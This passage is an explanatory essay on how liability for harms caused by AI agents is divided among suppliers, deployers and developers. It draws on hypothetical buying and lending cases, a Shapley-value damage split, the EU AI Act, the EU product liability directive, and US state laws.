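A defendant can escape liability altogether if another person's later act broke the chain of causation. The retailer would argue that it only placed an order and that the supplier then freely chose to withhold pay. Courts often accept that someone else's deliberate wrong breaks the chain, but not when the risk of that wrong made the defendant's conduct careless. If the retailer was careless because an $8 price suggested that wages would go unpaid, the supplier's failure to pay them doesn't break the chain.

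The model company has a better argument, because the retailer chose its goal and the supplier acted after the model company had done its work. That argument would be weaker if the company had seen its agent favour abusive suppliers in tests.

The hospital's wrong came before the lender's, so it can't have broken the chain of causation between the lender's offer and the extra $180. The hospital could argue that the lender's pricing broke the chain between its false bills and the overcharge. That argument depends on whether a hospital should expect people who receive frightening bills to borrow on bad terms. If it should, the patients could sue either the hospital or the lender for the $900,000.

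### Dividing the loss by what each company added

Percentages of fault are a matter of judgement, so two juries could easily disagree about them. In 2013 Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey proposed a more systematic way to share damages among liable parties, using the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern used the same method to divide a group's blame rather than damages.

The calculation starts with how much harm each combination of companies would have caused. If the supplier, the retailer and the model company all take part, the workers lose $1.2 million. Suppose a human purchasing manager, without the agent, would have found the same supplier but given it only a quarter of the order. The supplier and the retailer alone would then have caused a loss of $0.3 million. Any other combination causes no loss, because the abuse in this example needs both a factory and a buyer.

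The companies can join in six possible orders, and each is charged with the loss it adds when it joins. In millions of dollars:

| Order of joining | Supplier adds | Deployer adds | Developer adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier, deployer, developer | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Deployer, supplier, developer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Supplier, developer, deployer | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Developer, supplier, deployer | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
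| Deployer, developer, supplier | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer, deployer, supplier | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.45** | **0.30** |

The supplier and the retailer each pay $450,000, and the model company pays $300,000. These shares cover the full $1.2 million loss, and setting them did not require anyone to judge how immoral each party was.

That is also the flaw in the result, because the supplier deliberately kept its workers' pay but owes no more than a retailer that didn't know. The retailer's share would be the same whether it placed its orders before or after reading the charity's report. The method also ignores who has the money. In this example the supplier passes on all the withheld pay to the retailer, so the retailer would hand over $450,000 and keep $750,000 of the workers' wages. Dividing the loss only according to gain would be no better, because the supplier would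 then pay nothing.

The shares also depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The developer pays a third of whatever loss would not have occurred without it. If a human manager would have placed the full order with the same supplier, the developer's share falls to zero and the other two pay $600,000 each. If another buyer had a 90% chance of taking any capacity the retailer left unused, the supplier's share rises to $1.125 million, the retailer's falls to $45,000 and the developer's to $30,000. Each company would argue for the assumptions that reduced its own share.

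The split also depends on how many AI companies supply the agent's software. If the agent needs software from two companies instead of one, and does nothing without both, each pays $225,000. The AI companies' combined share rises from $300,000 to $450,000, while the retailer's falls to $375,000, although it has done nothing differently.

The Shapley value is therefore best used as a measure of causal contribution, which a court could adjust for knowledge, fault and gain. It should affect only what the companies owe one another, and the workers shouldn't have to wait for those shares to be settled before they are paid.

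### How the AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act mostly assigns duties in advance rather than dividing losses afterwards. The developer of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must assess its risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider.

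Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original developer must still give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what help they will give.

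These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy, so it may cover the loan agent. The lender could argue, though, that its system only decides when to make an offer and at what price. If the lender had set a general-purpose agent to judge creditworthiness, the lender would be the provider. Choosing suppliers isn't on the list, so Articles 25 and 26 would not apply to the buying agent even after 2027.

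### A product liability law that leaves out unpaid wages

The EU's new product liability law looks more promising for victims because they don't have to prove anyone was at fault. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The law, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

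Many of its rules would solve the problems the workers face elsewhere. All liable companies are jointly and severally liable. A company's liability to the victim doesn't shrink when someone else's act also contributed to the harm, and no contract can limit it. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the developer's representative instead. Courts must presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

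But the law covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Under its preamble, "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without any such damage, should not by itself trigger liability. The withheld wages and the extra $180 are both pure economic losses. Lost income counts only if it results from damage the law covers. If the stress of the loan gave a patient medically certified depression that cost her $9,000 in earnings, she could in principle claim the $9,000 but not the $180.

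She would also have to show that the loan agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be even harder for a worker hurt at the factory, because an agent that finds cheap goods isn't obviously unsafe.

The directive puts liability on whoever makes or sells the product. A retailer is liable under the directive if it builds an agent for its own use or sells one under its own name, but not if it only subscribes to one.

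National governments have to write these rules into their own laws. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and that eight other countries had published bills. Most of these countries let the manufacturer avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but Finland's bill doesn't. Denmark's bill would also make distributors liable unless they can show that they weren't negligent.

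In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which can include claims for lost money where national law allows them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The workers would still have had to show that the retailer or the model company owed them a duty of care. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

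In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act gives victims, including the workers and the patients, no right to compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed interest in liability rules to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which caused harm during testing, before any product was on sale.

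### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, which bans the "autonomous AI" defence, rules out assigning a share of the liability to the AI system itself. A jury might be inclined to blame the system, as the participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments were, but it would still have to divide the fault among people and organisations.

Anita Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that AB 316 and similar rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. But an agent may now pass parts of a task to agents from other companies. The retailer's agent might hire one agent to find factories and another to compare prices, without any human choosing that combination. Srinivasan points out that victims then can't show which agent caused the harm unless someone recorded what passed between the agents.

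One proposal would require records of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and a clear rule for dividing liability. Under one possible rule, the developer of the coordinating agent would be presumed mainly responsible unless it proved otherwise. This would give victims someone to sue, and that developer is probably in the best position to insist on good records from the other parties. But the presumption could be unfair to a small company whose agent relied on a much larger company's model.

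Colorado has tried to write the division into a statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 replacing the state's broader 2024 act. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about consumers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. LawFuel reported around mid-2026 that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's request to block the law, which xAI would file only after the state finished writing its detailed rules.

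A Colorado statute divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases. It creates no new joint and several liability, and existing law determines whether the division reduces what a victim can collect. The statute makes a developer liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

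To see how the Colorado rule might work, suppose the loan agent's prices unlawfully discriminated against disabled patients, and a court put 70% of the fault for a $900,000 loss on the lender and 30% on its software company. The lender's share would be $630,000 and the software company's $270,000. A contract that made the lender cover the software company's share would normally be void, although either company could still buy insurance. If the prices didn't discriminate, the rule wouldn't cover the overcharging. It also wouldn't cover the buying agent's choice of factory, because that isn't a decision about a consumer.

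### Contracts that move the risk

Where rules like Colorado's don't apply, companies can largely decide by contract who ultimately bears a loss. A software supplier may provide its product "as is", limit its liability to the fees it has received, or require the customer to indemnify it (cover what it has to pay others). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

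Suppose the model company charges the retailer 10% of the $2 million saving, or $200,000, and the retailer has agreed to indemnify it. The workers are not party to that contract, so they can still sue the model company. But if they collected $300,000, the model company could recover the full amount from the retailer and keep its $200,000 fee. A company confident of recovering everything from its customers has less reason to make its agent safer.

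Contracts can also move risk the other way. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's record of a discussion among companies, officials and academics in Singapore, reports that some developers offer to cover customers' copyright liability, and that banks negotiate specific terms because regulators hold them directly responsible for failures. Smaller customers can often only accept or reject the standard terms. Laws such as the Unfair Contract Terms Act limit how far a company can shift risk through such terms, but they may not help a large retailer with its own lawyers.

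### Who should carry the liability

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper by the software trade association BSA, argues that each company's duties should fit its role. Developers know how they built a model but generally not how customers use it. Integrators, which build the model into a product, know what they changed. Deployers know how they use it, deal with the people affected and can review the results. BSA compares this to privacy law, which distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that only process it for them.

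The argument makes sense for factory inspections, because the model company can't inspect a factory it has never heard of. It is a weaker reason for developers to know little about their customers, since a company that runs the agent on its own servers can ask what customers want it to do and watch for warning signs. BSA's paper is about duties, and it also leaves open who should pay when a company has failed in its duty and gone bankrupt.

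*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists uncertain legal liability among the problems with current protections. The committee says large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator, and responsibility placed on those best able to prevent the harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

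BSA and the committee therefore agree that responsibility should go to whoever can best prevent harm, but disagree about who that is. Both can be right about different risks. The retailer is better able to check one factory, while the model company is better able to stop its agent from favouring suspiciously low prices for every customer. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) makes the related point that a small business using AI may lack the access or power to fix a problem and needs a way to report it to the company that can.

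The British government has not taken up the proposals. Its deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's AI rules.

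Putting all the liability on deployers would be simple for victims, who can usually identify the company that bought the goods or made the loan. It could also influence developers indirectly. If a retailer expected to pay $1.2 million whenever its supplier withheld wages, a warning that cut the risk from 60% to 40% would save it $240,000 on average, so it should prefer an agent that gave such warnings. But this works only if deployers can tell which agents are safer and have a choice between them.

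If only developers were liable, the model company would have a strong reason to add the warning, but the retailer would have little reason to spend $50,000 checking a factory. Making both liable gives each a reason to act, even if neither pays the whole loss. If the retailer bore 30% of the liability, a check that cut the risk from 60% to 10% would save it $180,000 on average. If a model company supplying 200 such retailers bore only 10%, a $100,000 warning would save it $4.8 million.

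Those figures assume that every group of underpaid workers gets compensation. If only 1 in 10 did, the retailer's expected saving would fall to $18,000, less than the cost of the check. The model company's would fall to $480,000, still well above the cost of the warning. So when victims rarely win, liability may give only a developer with many customers a financial reason to act.
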